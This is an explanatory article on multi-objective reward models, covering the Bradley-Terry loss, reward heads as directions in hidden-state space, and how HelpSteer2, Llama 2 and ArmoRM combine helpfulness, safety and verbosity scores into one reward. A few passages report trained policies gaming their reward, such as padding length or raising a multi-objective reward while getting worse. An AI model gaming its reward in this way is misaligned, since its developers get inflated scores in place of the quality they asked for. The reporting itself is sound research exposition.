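# Multi-objective reward models: how their preference dimensions relate internally and what a single score hides

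## Reward models, preference dimensions and the space they are measured in

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, or score, that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models to train a language model, called the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A multi-objective reward model first scores each response on several named qualities, called objectives or attributes, such as helpfulness, safety and verbosity. It then combines these scores into a single number for training.

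### Training on human comparisons

The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers collect human comparisons of responses, train a reward model on them, and then train the policy on the reward model's score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models this way. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the training data itself contained a good deal of disagreement.

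In the last step the policy earns the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the score, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the copy's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those in its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

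RLHF is now only part of this kind of training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current version November 2026) places it beside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Learned reward models matter most where there is no checkable answer, as with most judgments about whether a response is helpful, safe or too long.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

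A comparison names a winner and gives no score. To get from one to the other, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1) = 1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that about 73 people in 100 would choose A. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the choice that the annotator actually made:

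$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is about 0.31 if the annotator chose A and about 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss, and the push from each pair is proportional to one minus the predicted probability of the annotator's actual choice. That factor is 0.27 for a correctly ordered pair with a gap of 1 and 0.02 for one with a gap of 4. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as a built-in emphasis on hard examples. Pairs that the model puts in the wrong order get an even stronger push.

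Only the gap enters the loss. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73 as scores of 2 and 1, and the added constant may differ from prompt to prompt, because an annotator always compares responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that this freedom carries over to the policy. The policy that solves the penalised problem above is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

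where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Adding any function of the prompt, $f(x)$, to the reward multiplies both numerator and denominator by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, and the factor cancels. The gap, by contrast, has a direct effect. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of A over B by $e$, about 2.7.

The loss fixes only the score differences between responses to the same prompt, so a response that scores 3 on a chemistry question is not necessarily better than one that scores 1 on a request for a poem. Because the loss doesn't set a zero point, Ouyang and colleagues had to choose one, and shifted their reward model's scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0.

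### Hidden states, heads and directions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, the hidden state. To build a reward model, developers usually take a trained language model, remove the part that predicts the next token, and attach a linear head. The head takes the hidden state $h$ of the last token at the last layer, which depends on the whole prompt and response, and turns it into a score:

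$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

The weight vector $w$ has one entry for every entry of $h$, and $b$ is a constant. In the two released models that Nadaf (2026) examined in *reward-lens*, $h$ has 4,096 entries. The constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so $r_A - r_B = w \cdot (h_A - h_B)$. The computation before the head can be complex, but the final step is only one multiplication and one addition per entry.

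We can therefore read $w$ as a direction in the 4,096-dimensional space of hidden states. Moving a hidden state along $w$ raises the score more than moving it the same distance in any other direction, and moving it at a right angle to $w$ leaves the score unchanged. Nadaf calls $w$ the "natural axis" for studying a reward model. A model with several objectives has one such vector for each objective. ArmoRM, introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), has 19.

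Researchers can also compute a direction for an attribute that has no head. They collect pairs of responses that differ in the attribute, such as a terse and a wordy version of the same answer, and average the differences between the paired hidden states. This average can point in quite a different direction from a head's weights, which describe how the score changes with the hidden state. Any claim about a model's "safety direction" therefore needs to include the method used to compute it.

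The standard measure of how two directions relate is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine between two heads' weight vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In a toy model with two-dimensional hidden states, suppose the helpfulness head has weights $(2,1)$ and the safety head has weights $(1,2)$. Their dot product is $2\cdot1 + 1\cdot2 = 4$ and each has length $\sqrt5$, so the cosine is $4/5 = 0.8$, an angle of about 37 degrees. Moving the hidden state a distance of 1 in the direction of the helpfulness weights raises the helpfulness score by about 2.24 and the safety score by about 1.79, which is 0.8 times as much.

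The cosine at which two directions count as related is partly a matter of convention. Nadaf's software labels a pair "aligned" above 0.5, "orthogonal" between −0.2 and 0.2, and "in-conflict" below −0.3, and leaves the values in between unlabelled. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even 0.2 is far from chance. This comparison is rough, because hidden states in real networks do not spread evenly over all directions.

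How two scores move together depends on where actual responses lie in the space as well as on the cosine between the two heads. Suppose the heads are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which are at a right angle, and the hidden states of three responses are $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,3)$. Both heads then rank the responses identically, even though their cosine is zero.

### Objectives that favour different responses

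A user writes: "My kitchen drain is blocked. What is the strongest thing I can pour down it?" Response A names caustic soda and gives the amount, the waiting time and the rinsing procedure in full, with one line about gloves. Response B explains at similar length why strong drain chemicals cause burns, and recommends a plunger or a plumber. Response C consists of the words "Caustic soda." Invented marks out of 4 might look like this:

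| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Brevity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full instructions | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| B: warning and alternatives | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| C: two words | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

A different response scores highest on each objective, and with equal weights the three responses tie. Training a policy on the sum would not favor any one of them over the others.

Exact ties like this are rare, but the same ambiguity exists in ordinary cases. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two answers to a question about what mitochondria do: a short, correct one and a long one that describes the job of a different part of the cell. RM-Mistral-7B, a released reward model, scores the correct answer 1.23 and the other −0.92, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.90 that the correct answer is preferred. The ranking is right, but the scores don't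 show whether accuracy, brevity or both produced it.

### Three places where a conflict can lie

When people say that helpfulness "conflicts" with safety in a reward model, they may be describing people's ratings, the network's internal representation, or the policy's training. Each claim requires a different kind of evidence.

Preference dimensions can conflict in the human ratings themselves, before any reward model is trained. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators ranked pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. On the question "How to become a serial killer", the fuller and better organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness, while the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which collected a separate preference dataset for each quality, states that the two "often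 stand in opposition to each other". Ouyang and colleagues faced the same conflict, and their annotators put helpfulness first when labelling training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

Two objectives would conflict in a reward model's internal representation if the parts of the network that serve one interfered with the parts that serve the other. Signs of this could include opposed objective directions, or a single neuron (one unit of a layer) that has to be more active for one objective and less active for the other. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, distinguish this from conflict in behaviour. They trained separate reward models for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for both, and first compared the scores. On one request about an email, the harmlessness model scored a refusal higher, while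 the other two scored the informative answer higher. They then searched inside the networks for the cause.

Training the policy can also create a conflict between dimensions. The drift penalty limits how much the policy can change, so changes that raise the score through length leave less room for changes that improve safety. Wang and colleagues cite the familiar outcome of policies that write more than necessary because the reward model scores longer responses higher regardless of quality.

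Conflicting ratings do not imply a conflict in the network's representation or in the policy's behavior. A network can represent helpfulness and safety along separate directions, and so accurately represent, for the drain question, that A is more helpful and B is safer. A policy can also do well on both qualities despite opposed ratings. The 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants found that policies trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful output, while policies trained for both were very helpful and much less harmful. On most prompts the two qualities probably do not compete, and the policy can improve on both.

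### What RewardBench and RewardBench 2 measure

Most published reward models come with a score on one of two benchmarks, both led by researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) pairs each prompt with one chosen and one rejected response. A reward model gets a prompt right if it scores the chosen response higher, so guessing earns 50%. The prompts fall into chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, and a fifth group of older test sets counts at half weight. Because the benchmark only compares responses to the same prompt, it tests what the Bradley-Terry loss determines, which is how a model scores those responses relative to each other.

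*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the first version, and models score about 20 points lower on it. Most of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished human requests. In five of its six domains (factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, and focus, meaning staying on topic), the model has to score one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%. The sixth domain, ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model scores every right answer to these questions above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the spread among the right answers.

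Malik and colleagues also tested whether the benchmark score predicts how useful a reward model is. Across 113 reward models, the score correlated at 0.87 with how well each model picked the best of 16 responses. It predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. In 17 training runs, reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 all produced similarly good policies, except when the reward model came from a different lineage or was trained on different prompts than the policy. In those cases the policy did markedly worse, even when the reward model scored high.

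Both benchmarks score models by kind of prompt, not by objective, and one category can contain opposite demands. Of the 740 safety prompts in RewardBench, 490 should be refused and 250 only sound dangerous and should be answered. A reward model that always scored the refusal higher would get 66% on "safety" even if it couldn't tell the two kinds apart. Huo and colleagues object more generally that a ranking test only records which response the model prefers and gives no information about each preference dimension.

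A high benchmark score therefore doesn't show how a multi-objective reward model's objective directions are oriented relative to one another, or whether conflicts in people's ratings are visible inside the network. It also doesn't show what information is lost to readers and to the policy being trained when a single reward score replaces several.

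## How several scores become one: fixed weights, a switch and a learned gate

Reinforcement learning needs one number per response, so developers who build a reward model with several scores also have to choose a rule for combining them. This step is called scalarization. Most rules are a form of weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

Here $r_i$ is the score on objective $i$, $g_i$ is its weight and $k$ is the number of objectives. The rules differ mainly in what the weights depend on. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 reward models use the same weights for every prompt. Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2 and used a rule that gives one a weight of 1 and the other 0. ArmoRM has a gate, a small network that computes new weights for each prompt.

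### Fixed weights in HelpSteer2

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of human ratings and the reward models Nvidia trained on it. Annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity (how much education the language requires) and verbosity. The dataset is small, with 10,681 prompts and two responses to each.

Nvidia built one reward model on Llama 3 70B and another on its own Nemotron-4 340B, which have 70 billion and 340 billion parameters. In both, a single linear layer turns the final hidden state into five numbers, one per attribute, which is equivalent to giving each attribute its own linear head. Training minimizes the squared difference between each output and the human rating, so a prediction of 2.5 for a response rated 3 adds 0.25 to the loss.

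Fitting ratings this way, called regression, gives the scores a fixed zero point and scale. Wang, Dong and colleagues point out that this makes the scores comparable across prompts, unlike Bradley-Terry scores.

They report different weights for different uses:

| Attribute | 340B model, on RewardBench | 70B model, on RewardBench | 70B model, training a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
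| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Verbosity | −0.33 | −0.40 | 0 |

(The paper prints the 340B model's helpfulness weight as "0, 3", which must be a slip for 0.3, because the list would otherwise have one entry too many.)

On the benchmark, every attribute has a positive weight except verbosity, which has a negative one. For the 70B model, two extra points of verbosity lower the score by 0.8, as much as one extra point of correctness raises it. A response rated two points wordier than average must therefore be rated one point more correct to tie with a response of average length, if their other ratings are equal. The formula penalizes length but favors expert vocabulary, because complexity has a positive weight.

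Wang, Dong and colleagues chose these weights by searching for the ones that worked best on RewardBench, so the weights reflect that benchmark's criteria for a better answer rather than Nvidia's view of what matters in a response. They then reported the models' RewardBench scores with the same weights, 92.0 for the 340B model and 88.8 for the 70B model, averaged over the four main categories. The search probably inflated these scores only a little, since it adjusted five numbers against 2,985 prompts.

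For policy training, the developers dropped complexity and verbosity and used what they call a goodness score:

$$0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

In one training method, they generated ten responses to each prompt and used this score to pick the best and worst as a training pair. In another, they used the score as the reward for reinforcement learning, after subtracting the mean score of the HelpSteer2 responses and dividing by the standard deviation. They justify the goodness score, too, by how well it separates good from bad responses to RewardBench prompts. They therefore used the same benchmark to justify including a length penalty in one formula and omitting it from the other, which suggests that the benchmark doesn't constrain the weights very tightly.

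Annotators marked each response as safe or unsafe, but none of the five heads predicts that label. The reward models still reached 91.5% and 92.8% in RewardBench's safety category. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that the models may have implicitly learned to associate helpful responses with safe ones. If so, the "helpfulness" head partly measures safety, and a head's name doesn't fully describe what it measures.

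The obvious weakness of fixed weights is that they trade objectives off at the same rate for every prompt. A point of safety counts as much in an answer about long division as in one about explosives. Wang, Xiong and colleagues, who built ArmoRM, call fixed weights "too rigid" for this reason. They argue that safety should have a large weight when a prompt could easily trigger an unsafe response and a small one when a user wants help with mathematics.

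### A switch between two reward models in Llama 2

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes a set of open language models and how the company trained their chat versions. Annotators compared pairs of responses for helpfulness in one stage and for safety in another, under separate guidelines. Meta then trained two complete reward models, one for each quality, because it expected a single model to have trouble where helpfulness and safety trade off.

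The developers also trained each model on some of the other's data. Helpfulness comparisons made up 10% of the safety model's training mix, and the developers found them especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe.

On Meta's held-out helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed with the annotators 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On the safety comparisons, the safety model reached 64.5% and the helpfulness model 62.8%. The specialized model therefore led by about seven points on helpfulness and less than two on safety. *Llama 2* attributes the pattern to tension between the two objectives and concludes that separate models make the task easier. The comparison can't establish that, because it doesn't include a model trained for both objectives.

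During reinforcement learning, one of the two scores counts and the other has no effect:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag, or if } R_s < 0.15\\ R_h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. The switch selects $R_s$ for every prompt the developers had tagged as one that might elicit an unsafe response. For all other prompts, it selects $R_h$ unless $R_s$ is below 0.15, in which case it selects $R_s$.

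At that threshold, 89% of the responses the safety model flagged on Meta's safety test set were unsafe (precision 0.89), but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe ones (recall 0.55). If the threshold misses an unsafe response to an untagged prompt, that response receives its full helpfulness score. How often this happened depends on how many of the risky prompts had tags.

The logit function, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, maps $R_c$ from the range 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. Whitening then rescales the results to a standard spread, which gives the final reward. The developers found that whitening made training more stable and kept the reward in balance with the drift penalty.

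The switch makes the combined score jump at the safety threshold. For example, if a response to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.16, $R_c$ is 0.9 and the logit is about 2.2. If the safety score is 0.14 instead, $R_c$ is 0.14 and the logit is about −1.8. Above the threshold, safety has no further effect, so raising the safety score from 0.16 to 0.99 does not change the reward. On a tagged prompt, helpfulness has no effect, so a curt refusal and a tactful, informative one get the same reward if they are equally safe.

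The formula can also score a less safe response above a safer one that is equally helpful. Suppose two responses to an untagged prompt both have a helpfulness score of 0.05, and their safety scores are 0.14 and 0.9. The less safe response falls below the threshold, so it gets its safety score of 0.14, while the safer one gets its helpfulness score of 0.05. This is probably rare, since it requires a response that is both unhelpful and unsafe, but it could never happen with a weighted sum whose weights are positive.

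Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, a newsletter post, praises using two models but says the method needs work when the models strongly disagree, as when a response scores high on helpfulness and low on safety. The switch resolves such cases by discarding one of the scores.

Rules of this kind are still used in 2026 and are often called "gating", although they use a response's own scores rather than a network that reads the prompt. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) separates bottom-line criteria, such as factual consistency, from behavioral ones. When any bottom-line score is near zero, the whole reward shrinks, however good the behavioral scores are. According to the paper, a plain weighted sum would let a policy raise the easy scores, such as those based on length, at the expense of factual consistency. In *CONCUR* (2026), the main score for each task gates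 a separate reward for brevity, which is full up to a reference length and falls to zero at twice that length.

When a policy has learned to exploit a multi-objective reward, the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) likewise recommends making the behavioral rewards conditional on a correct answer instead of adjusting the weights again. In the project it describes, this stopped the policy from raising its reward by getting worse. The main risk, according to the guide, is that if almost every answer is wrong, the policy rarely receives the behavioral rewards and learns almost nothing from them.

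### A learned gate in ArmoRM

Wang, Xiong and colleagues designed ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model) so that people could take its score apart and adjust it. In their example, a response gets a high score, 40% of it for helpfulness and 60% for length. A developer who sees this breakdown could spot the bias toward length, which the total alone would not show, and set the weight of length to zero.

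They started from an existing reward model, which four of the five had earlier helped train from Llama 3 8B with the Bradley-Terry loss. They removed its head and froze the rest, the backbone, so their own training did not change it.

On top of the backbone they fitted a linear layer with 19 outputs, using ratings from eight datasets:

| Dataset | Rated examples | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
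| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | safety |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability (all for code) |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | overall score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | a language model's verdict |
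| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | shares UltraFeedback's instruction following |

The datasets use different scales, so the developers converted all ratings to a range from 0 to 1, with "safe" as 1 and "unsafe" as 0. They kept similarly named objectives separate because different judges had applied different criteria. For example, the HelpSteer ratings of helpfulness came from 200 people in the United States, while the UltraFeedback ratings came from GPT-4. The 19 objectives therefore cover fewer than 19 distinct qualities, and at least three of the objectives are overall verdicts.

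The model learns from ratings because pairwise comparisons lose information. A pair of responses rated 1 and 5 and a pair rated 2 and 3 both become "the second is better". The training loss is the squared error between predicted and actual ratings. Each example has ratings from only one dataset, so the loss skips the missing ones. Because the backbone is frozen, training is ordinary linear regression. The developers stored the hidden states and ran the fit on a CPU.

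Before combining the scores, ArmoRM subtracts from each a share of the verbosity score, because most of the 19 objectives rise with verbosity.

The gate then sets the weights. Its input is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The language model processes text from left to right, so this hidden state doesn't depend on the response, and the model computes it anyway on its way to scoring the response. The gate passes it through three hidden layers of 1,024 units each and produces 19 numbers, $z_1$ to $z_{19}$. A softmax function turns these into weights that are never negative and always add up to 1:

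$$g_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{19} e^{z_j}}$$

The final score is the sum of the 19 corrected scores, each multiplied by its weight. The gate can reduce an objective's influence to almost nothing, but because no weight can be negative, it can't penalize a response for scoring high on that objective. The HelpSteer2 formula does penalize responses for verbosity.

To train the gate, Wang, Xiong and colleagues went back to pairwise comparisons, about a million of them from ten datasets. These cover general chat, safety, code and step-by-step mathematics. The backbone and the 19 heads stayed fixed, and only the gate and one scaling factor, $\beta$, could change:

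$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(R_{\text{chosen}} - R_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

This $\beta$, which is unrelated to the drift penalty, multiplies the gap between two final scores. That gap is usually small because the ratings lie between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1. Without $\beta$, a gap of 0.02 would correspond to a probability of 0.505, barely better than a coin toss. With $\beta$ at its starting value of 100, it corresponds to 0.88.

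Training adjusted the gate to produce the mix of weights that best predicted which response the annotators chose, with no rule that safety matters for dangerous prompts. A large honesty weight for some prompt means that the honesty head helped predict choices on similar prompts. It could have helped for reasons unrelated to honesty, for example because it tracks overall quality well.

### The same two responses under each rule

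Suppose a prompt has two candidate responses. Response A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and response B scores 0.6 for both. Take these scores as already corrected for verbosity. If the gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, A wins:

$$A: 0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69 \qquad B: 0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.60$$

If the gate reads a riskier prompt and reverses the weights, B wins:

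$$A: 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.41 \qquad B: 0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.60$$

The order changes when the weight of helpfulness passes 4/7, or about 0.57. Fixed weights and the Llama 2 switch treat the same pair as follows:

| Rule | A | B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights of 0.5 each, any prompt | 0.55 | 0.60 | B |
| Switch, untagged prompt | 0.90 | 0.60 | A |
| Switch, tagged prompt | 0.20 | 0.60 | B |
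| Gate at (0.7, 0.3) | 0.69 | 0.60 | A |
| Gate at (0.3, 0.7) | 0.41 | 0.60 | B |

The gate and the switch can both reverse the order from one prompt to another, but they handle an unexpectedly unsafe response differently. All responses to a prompt share the same gate weights, so for any single prompt ArmoRM is a fixed weighted sum. If the prompt looks harmless, the gate is at (0.7, 0.3), and A's safety score drops from 0.2 to 0.1, A's total falls only to 0.66 and it still beats B. Under the Llama 2 rule, A's safety score would fall below the threshold, so its final score would drop from 0.9 to 0.1.

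### Nineteen readouts of a space trained for one preference

The frozen backbone limits what ArmoRM can show about how preference dimensions relate. Before the 19 heads were added, Bradley-Terry training had shaped the backbone so that one weight vector could separate preferred responses from rejected ones. That training favored separate representations of helpfulness, honesty and safety only where they helped predict the overall choice. Much of what the original language model had learned about text presumably survived, but the heads can use only the information that is linearly decodable from the backbone's output.

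If the ratings for many attributes rise with overall preference, regression will tend to give each attribute's vector a component along the direction the backbone already used for preference. Two of ArmoRM's vectors could therefore point in similar directions either because people who like one quality tend to like the other, or because the backbone had already merged the two. We can't tell which from the angle between the vectors. Fitting the same 19 heads to the original Llama 3 8B, before any preference training, and comparing the angles would be a useful control.

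Because the backbone was frozen when the heads were fitted, the squared-error loss splits into 19 separate regressions, and training doesn't push the heads' vectors together or apart. The safety vector was fitted only on BeaverTails examples, and the code-style vector only on CodeUltraFeedback. No training example has both a BeaverTails safety rating and a HelpSteer helpfulness rating, so the relation between those two vectors doesn't reflect how anyone weighed safety against helpfulness in the same response. For the HelpSteer2 models, by contrast, annotators rated every response on all five attributes, and training could adjust the network underneath the heads.

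### What the benchmark results show about decomposition

On RewardBench, in mid-2024, ArmoRM scored 89.0, against 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that had supplied its backbone. Wang, Xiong and colleagues report these results by category:

| Category | ArmoRM | Bradley-Terry model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.9 | 99.4 | −2.5 |
| Harder chat | 76.8 | 65.1 | +11.7 |
| Safety | 92.2 | 87.8 | +4.4 |
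| Reasoning | 97.3 | 86.4 | +10.9 |
| Older test sets (half weight) | 74.3 | 74.9 | −0.6 |

ArmoRM's complete recipe clearly improved overall performance, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues take as evidence that their design works. But the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of splitting preference into attributes, because several things changed at once. ArmoRM's added parts learned from some 585,000 rated examples and about a million comparisons. The code and mathematics data among these could alone explain much of the gain in reasoning, and the verbosity correction could explain part of the gain on harder chat prompts.

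The gate is also much larger than the 19 heads. With 4,096 inputs and the layer sizes given above, it has about 6.3 million weights, compared with about 78,000 in the heads, and it was trained directly on pairwise choices. A fair test would keep the frozen backbone and the new data, but replace the 19 attribute heads with a single new head or 19 unlabeled ones. The paper doesn't include this comparison, but it lists another preference model built on Llama 3 8B that scored 85.7, so other methods could close part of the gap.

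*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) says that ArmoRM ranked first on RewardBench at release, though a table from ArmoRM's own developers puts Nvidia's 340B HelpSteer2 model slightly ahead, with a score of 89.3. By September 2025, ArmoRM had fallen to 24th on the leaderboard, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026).

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that ArmoRM scores 66.5 on the harder RewardBench 2. In the same comparison, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model of the same size, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, scores 71.8, and one with 1.7 billion parameters scores 68.3. The highest score in Malik and colleagues' table of leading models is 84.1, achieved by another 8B model from the Skywork team that has a single output and no attributes.

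These newer results show that a reward model can reach the top of these benchmarks without attribute scores, but they don't show that decomposition is harmful. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models learned from 26 million carefully selected comparisons, and Liu and colleagues credit the models' success to the quantity and quality of that data. Liu and colleagues also compared several 27B reward models derived from the same Gemma model. The original had the best average, ahead of every variant with a modified loss, though they caution that this may not hold for other model families.

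ArmoRM's 5.4-point lead on RewardBench is weak evidence that its combined score would train a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the quality of the policies trained with them.

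## What a weighted sum keeps and what it discards

For any one prompt, a gated model with 19 heads ranks responses exactly as some model with a single head would. All responses to a prompt share the same gate weights, and a weighted sum of linear scores is itself a linear score:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_i g_i(x)\,(w_i\cdot h) = \Big(\sum_i g_i(x)\,w_i\Big)\cdot h = w_{\text{eff}}(x)\cdot h$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight vector of head $i$ and $h$ is the hidden state. The heads' constants add the same amount to every response to a prompt, so they cancel when we compare those responses. The model's effective direction for that prompt, $w_{\text{eff}}(x)$, is the gate-weighted sum of the heads' weight vectors.

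### The effective direction of a gated model

The toy heads from earlier have weights $(2,1)$ for helpfulness and $(1,2)$ for safety. A gate at $(0.7, 0.3)$ gives the effective direction $(1.7, 1.3)$, and a gate at $(0.3, 0.7)$ gives $(1.3, 1.7)$. If response A's hidden state minus response B's is $(1,-1)$, A scores 1 point higher on helpfulness and 1 point lower on safety. A's overall score is then 0.4 higher than B's with the helpfulness-heavy gate and 0.4 lower with the safety-heavy gate. The two effective directions differ only by a rotation of about 15 degrees.

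A weighted sum applies the same weights to every response, so it can't adjust the balance between helpfulness and safety for a particular answer. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, losing a point of safety lowers the score as much as losing 3/7 of a point of helpfulness, whether the answer was almost harmless or already dangerous. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects to sums because enough extra helpfulness can offset a breach of safety, legality or privacy that should be non-negotiable.

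Because the gate's weights are never negative, the effective direction always lies between the heads. A response that scores higher on every objective therefore ranks higher under every gate setting, and if the heads point nearly the same way, the gate can hardly change any ranking. The toy heads are 37 degrees apart, so no gate could turn the effective direction by more than that.

ArmoRM's verbosity correction complicates this slightly. The model subtracts $\lambda_i$ times the verbosity score from each objective score, which adds a term to the effective direction:

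$$w_{\text{eff}}(x) = \sum_i g_i(x)\,w_i - \Big(\sum_i g_i(x)\,\lambda_i\Big)\,w_{\text{verbosity}}$$

Wang and colleagues chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with verbosity on the UltraFeedback data. $\lambda_i$ is positive where the original score rises with verbosity. A high verbosity score can therefore lower the total, even though no gate weight is negative.

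Nadaf points out that such a model has no single "reward direction". The *reward-lens* software uses the plain mean of ArmoRM's 19 vectors by default, which Nadaf considers the right approximation for aggregate analyses. The mean matches the effective direction only when the gate weights all objectives equally for a given prompt, and it leaves out the verbosity correction. Describing how ArmoRM scores dangerous requests, for example, requires the gate's actual weights on those requests.

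*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same algebra to build preferences from parts. A weighted sum of 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions can express any linear preference over a 4,096-dimensional hidden state. ArmoRM's heads span at most 19 dimensions of that space, and every weighting its gate produces gives a direction within that span.

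### Score differences that cancel

With weights of 0.5 each, a response with scores $(0.9, 0.1)$ and one with scores $(0.5, 0.5)$ both get 0.5. The Bradley-Terry probability that either is preferred to the other is therefore 0.5, and a policy receives the same reward for producing either one. *ParetoHqD* (2025) places such pairs on the same contour line of the sum and calls the resulting preference signal ambiguous.

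Unequal weights can also hide differences between responses. With weights of $(0.7, 0.3)$ for helpfulness and safety, responses with scores $(0.5, 0.9)$ and $(0.8, 0.2)$ both get 0.62, so a 0.3 rise in helpfulness offsets a 0.7 fall in safety. In general, a change $\delta$ in the objective scores leaves the total unchanged whenever $g \cdot \delta = 0$, where $g$ is the vector of weights. Such changes have one independent direction when there are two objectives and 18 when there are 19.

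The loss occurs only at the addition. A developer who logs the separate scores can still tell the two responses apart, but the policy can't, because it receives only the total. (Normalizing the combined rewards during training can discard still more.)

### The Pareto frontier and the limit of linear weights

Some responses can never come first under a weighted sum whose weights are nonnegative and not all zero. Suppose three responses have helpfulness and safety scores of $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.4,0.4)$. With weights $a$ and $b$, their totals are $a$, $b$ and $0.4(a+b)$. Since $a+b$ is at most twice the larger weight, the balanced response's total is at most 0.8 times the larger weight, so one of the other two beats it. Two equal negative weights would put the balanced response first among these three, but they would put a response with scores $(0,0)$ higher still.

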